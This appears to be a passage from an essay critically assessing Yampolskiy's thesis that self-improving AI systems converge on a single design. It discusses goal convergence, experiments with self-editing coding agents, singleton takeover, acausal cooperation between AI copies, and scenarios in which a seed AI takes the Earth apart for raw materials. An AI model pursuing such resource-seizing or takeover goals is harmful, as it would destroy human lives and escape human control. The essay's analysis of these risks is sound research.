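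Häggström's reply works well for agents with one explicit final goal. It is less convincing for agents like humans, whose goals are often vague or inconsistent, and who may have no final goal to serve as the standard. However, Yampolskiy expects systems to end up resembling AIXI, and Müller and Cannon themselves agree that AIXI and similar systems have "no room for a revision of reward functions". If Yampolskiy is right about the design, these systems would lose the ability to revise their goals, which might have brought those goals together.

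Reflection would also need something to converge on. Häggström lists three conditions under which it could lead every superintelligence to the same morality:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
3. Any such agent that knows it is compelled to act on it.

Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that they all hold. But he admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which would be false if the conditions held. A true morality also might not be good for humans. If it required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

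The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is more hopeful, and thinks that advanced minds may converge on compassionate values. They would not do so just because cooperation is useful. As Armstrong notes, a system that cooperates only as a means will stop when cooperation no longer serves its purpose. For Goertzel to be right, compassion would have to become a final goal, through moral insight or some other process that favours it as intelligence grows.

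Training might be such a process. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn both from the same texts. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He also argues that an intelligence without values could not function in the real world because it could not tell which of countless possibilities were relevant.

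That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could attach an arbitrary goal to a practical system as easily as to AIXI. But a system can need some sense of relevance without needing human values, because what is relevant to making paperclips differs from what is relevant to raising a child. And if language models do share values, those values come from their training data, not their architecture. A system that replaced most of its code might not keep them.

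Häggström, crediting Armstrong, suggests picturing a system's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. A path can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but all paths end at the true morality if his three conditions hold. There could also be several end points, each attracting the systems that start near it, or none, if goals never settle. Yampolskiy's goal convergence requires a single end point. If there were several, the seed AI's goal would still matter because it would affect which one the system reached.

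## Would every future look the same?

Even if all self-improving systems were heading toward the same program, the choice of seed AI could still matter in the long run, because systems could get stuck at different points on the way. Copies of one program could also compete with each other.

### Getting stuck along the way

Yampolskiy describes several obstacles that could stop self-improving systems at different designs, though he does not apply them to the convergence thesis. One is that the space of possible designs may contain local maxima, which are designs that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. A system that accepts only improvements will stop at the first local maximum it reaches, and its starting point determines which one that is. A system that tolerates temporary losses can move past a local maximum, but with no guarantee of finding a better design.

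Another obstacle is the build-up of initially harmless bugs. Yampolskiy worries that they will eventually make a system break down or misjudge its own successors. Misjudgment is the bigger problem for convergence, because a system that cannot tell better versions from worse ones may keep running but stop improving.

A system may also be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle. He adds that the intelligence needed for self-understanding might grow exponentially with a system's complexity, so a system that understands itself at first could lose that ability by improving. If so, a seed with a tidy design might improve further than one with a tangled design. Trial and error partly avoids this problem, since a system can test a change without understanding it, but the tests have to be good enough to catch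 subtle bugs.

People might also stop a system on purpose. Yampolskiy would like to be able to program a seed AI to improve itself up to a certain level, then pause and wait for instructions.

A defender of convergence can reply that a very capable system would not stay stuck at a local maximum for long, because it could search from thousands of different starting designs at once or design a successor from scratch. That seems plausible, but it helps less with errors in judgment, because a system that judges designs by a faulty test would use the same test to choose among the results.

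### Evidence from coding agents

Coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software, give some evidence on whether starting points matter. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when repeated revision runs out of room. If quality has a ceiling *B*, all the gains together cannot exceed the distance from the starting quality V<sub>0</sub> to that ceiling:

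η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + η<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ B − V<sub>0</sub>

Here η<sub>1</sub> is the gain in the first round, and so on. An agent that starts at 0.2 with a ceiling of 1 can gain 0.1 per round for at most eight rounds. Its gains must therefore shrink towards zero as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. The gains can continue only if that set grows, and even then they may not.

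The set might grow without any change to the language model, because an agent can rewrite its scaffold (the tools, tests and instructions around the model). For example, it could write a script that tests parts of a program in isolation, then use the script to check repairs it could not check before. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that each model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise.

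Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had agents based on two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku, revise solutions to 55 real software problems over up to four rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gains from successive revisions were 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 for Sonnet, and 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 for Haiku. These figures fit the theory but do not confirm it. Work stopped on a problem once its tests passed, so the later averages include more zeros and the remaining problems were harder. Before AI tools, human programmers also made smaller and smaller changes over a session. The researchers propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold, but they have not run it.

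Gains can level off at different heights. Sonnet solved 85–89% of the problems, depending on the feedback it received, and Haiku solved 44–49%, so the choice of model clearly mattered over four rounds. But these agents revised only their solutions, so the experiment does not show what would happen to agents that could also improve their own design.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks one each round, usually one with a high score and few descendants. That version uses a diagnosis of its failures to edit its own code, producing a new version for testing. The language model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%.

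The system seems to have run into local maxima, since two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their parents. A variant that always built on the highest scorer reached only 39.7%, and one that kept only its latest working version reached 23%. The search method therefore seems to affect where a system ends up, even with the same seed and model. But the main SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks, so chance may explain part of the gap.

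On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, three runs from the same seed averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. That is good evidence of similar ability, but Zhang and colleagues report only the scores, without comparing the final designs. Versions with the same aim can also differ a lot. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points to two versions that both tried to add more precise editing, one of which scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

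Zhang and colleagues also put other language models into the version that scored best on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original design. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23% to 33%. So a design that evolved around one model can help others, although the score still depends heavily on the model. The researchers did not start the self-improvement process from different models.

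A later system comes closer to Yampolskiy's definition of RSI because it can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested it on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Some runs began with a simple agent, and others with agents that had already improved themselves at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. After 200 rounds, median accuracy was 0.610 for the runs that began with the simple agent and 0.640 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

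The starting point mattered far more in an earlier test that kept the improvement procedure fixed. After 50 rounds, the systems that started simple still had a median score of zero, while the experienced ones reached 0.630. The tests differ in length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rewriting the procedure. Still, the results fit the idea that a poor start matters less once a system can improve its own improvement procedure.

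These results only weakly support convergence on similar abilities. There were five runs of each kind, and the 95% confidence intervals, 0.510–0.680 and 0.550–0.720, are wide enough to allow a real difference. All the agents also descended from the same original program.

The *Hyperagents* experiments include one comparison of designs. Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite its rule for choosing which version to build on, which at first was a random choice. Within a few rounds, all five runs invented a rule of the same type. It adds a bonus to each version's score,

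*w* · √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

where *n* is the number of descendants the version already has, *N* is the total for all versions, and *w* sets the size of the bonus. The rule favours versions that score well or that the system has rarely tried. Later the runs added various other features, and they did not consistently find a strong rule.

The five runs may have produced the same rule because they all used the same language model, which reproduced a textbook answer. The rule belongs to a family that computer scientists described in 2002, and the model's training data probably covered it. The result resembles the convergence Yampolskiy predicts on a small scale, but runs with models trained on different data would be a better test.

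All of these systems are very far from the limit that Yampolskiy's thesis is about. They edit the software around a language model that someone else trained, and in the main experiments they cannot change their tasks or the scoring. *Hyperagents* reports that gains flatten within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks are fixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a related system, notes that the ceiling for coding agents keeps rising as language models improve, so a plateau today is weak evidence about the limits of intelligence. Yampolskiy argues that systems start to shrink their code once they can't become more capable. Today's agents mostly add code, such as a memory or a log of past scores.

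### One program, many agents

Even if the systems converged on identical code, they could still compete with each other, as two copies of a chess program do when they play a game. Yampolskiy infers that this convergence would produce a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, but identical code does not guarantee that.

Whether copies act as one agent depends on whether their goal refers to the agent that has it. "Calculate as many digits of pi as possible" gives every copy the same aim. "Get as much energy as possible for yourself" is also the same line of code in every copy, but each copy wants the energy for itself. AIXI has a goal of this kind, since each AIXI maximises its own reward. Copies of the design Yampolskiy expects could therefore be rivals.

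In September 2026, Yampolskiy remarked that copies of one model can each say "it's also me". That could be true of their code even if the copies compete with each other for energy.

Copies with the same impersonal goal might all work towards it, but they could not make every decision together if they were far apart. Yampolskiy himself expects a very large system to pack its matter tightly, because computing across it becomes less efficient as it grows. Signals take about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so copies at opposite ends would have to act on different information for most of their history.

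A singleton could also arise without convergence. If one system got far enough ahead to stop all others from developing, it would control everything, whatever its design.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter expected the diversity of minds to grow enormously once minds were software, because they would be easy to copy and alter. His prediction of a society of AIXIs could also be right if competition later reduced that diversity. The period of diversity could still last long enough to determine which minds own what.

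### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

Yampolskiy speculates that converged systems could cooperate across cosmic distances without communicating. They would realise that they are "the same agent with the same architecture" and could perfectly simulate each other's future behaviour. This is a form of acausal cooperation, in which each agent reasons about how the other decides.

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows what such cooperation requires. Two copies of a program, A and B, run in different galaxies. Each has material that is worth 2 units of resources to itself but 3 to the other copy, which is short of that material. Each must decide whether to send its material before it can learn what the other has done. The table gives the resources A and B end up with, in that order.

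| | B sends | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose first that both copies want the same outcome, as many digits of pi as possible, and do not care who calculates them. Then only the total matters to them:

| | B sends | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 6 | 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5 | 4 |

A does better by sending, whatever B does, since 6 is more than 5 and 5 is more than 4. The same is true for B. They cooperate without simulating each other or even knowing that they are copies. Two completely different programs with this goal would do the same, so the shared architecture adds nothing.

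Now suppose that each copy wants resources for itself. In the original table, A gets more by keeping its material whatever B does: 2 instead of 0 if B also keeps its material, and 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both keep their material and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each.

Being copies might help them. If they are in exactly the same situation and nothing in the program is random, they will make the same choice, so they can only get 3 each or 2 each. A copy that reasons this way will send its material.

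Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice would cause. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A should keep the material. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its choice as evidence. A's decision to send is strong evidence that B will send too, so A should send. Two copies that follow causal decision theory will end up with 2 each, even if they know they are identical. Converged systems would therefore cooperate in this case only if their shared design included a suitable way of making decisions.

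They would also need to be in similar enough situations. Let *p* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A. For an agent that follows evidential decision theory, the expected value is 3*p* for sending and 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*, for keeping. Sending is better only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If two copies have different memories, neighbours and energy supplies, *p* might be below that, even with the same code.

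Perfect simulation would remove the uncertainty, but Yampolskiy's paper gives reasons to doubt that it is possible. He writes that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result. Modelling a copy of the same size would presumably take as much memory. A would also need to know everything that B had observed, and that information might take millions of years to arrive.

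Another difficulty is that AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains another AIXI. A practical relative of AIXI might be able to recognise its copies, but Yampolskiy does not say how.

Finally, each system has to know what the other wants. In the example, A knows which material B is short of. Real systems in distant galaxies would have to guess whether the other exists and what help it would find useful.

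### Humanity's destiny

In his third inference, Yampolskiy suggests that humanity may be going through a much slower process of recursive self-improvement that leads to the same end point. If so, people could learn their ultimate destiny, their purpose in life and their coherent extrapolated volition by studying a converged system. The last is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

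However, humanity does not clearly meet Yampolskiy's own definition of a self-improving system. He writes that today's AI research is not self-improvement in the full sense because the human scientists who do it remain unenhanced. That could change if people learned to redesign their own brains, but they might choose not to.

Even if humanity were on this path, the end point would not have to be humanity's purpose. Everyone who lives long enough grows old, but few people think growing old is the purpose of their life. If the converged system had kept the goal of its seed AI, studying that goal would show what the seed AI's programmers had asked for, which could be very different from what humanity would want on reflection.

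### Decisions made before the limit

Yampolskiy expects futures to look alike in one respect. He thinks a rapidly self-improving AI could spread at the speed of light, turning the matter around it into a sphere of computronium, or matter arranged for computing. Two such spheres might look the same from outside even if one was calculating digits of pi and the other was hosting billions of digital people.

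Bargaining could reduce these differences. Replies to Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis suggest that powerful agents might merge their goals by negotiation. Suppose a paperclip maker and a pi calculator are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of their resources. If the winner took the rest, each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting, compared with 50% from an even split. They might go further and rewrite themselves to pursue a mixture of paperclips and digits, so that neither had to guard against the other. An agent that normally protects its goal could accept this change because it would expect the change to produce more of what it currently wants.

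Such a merger would give the two systems one goal, but that goal would depend on their original goals and how strong each system was. If the paperclip maker had met a system whose goal was human welfare, the merged system would have pursued both paperclips and welfare. Systems too far apart to negotiate might never merge, and people with no bargaining power might get nothing.

Early decisions could matter even if every system ended up with the same code and the same goal. Two seed AIs might both reach the final design after a hundred years, but in the tenth year the first takes the Earth apart for raw materials, while the second leaves it alone. Their final programs would be identical, but only the second would share its world with living people. Even if the first AI's final goal gave it a reason to regret the loss, it could not bring back people of whom no record survived.
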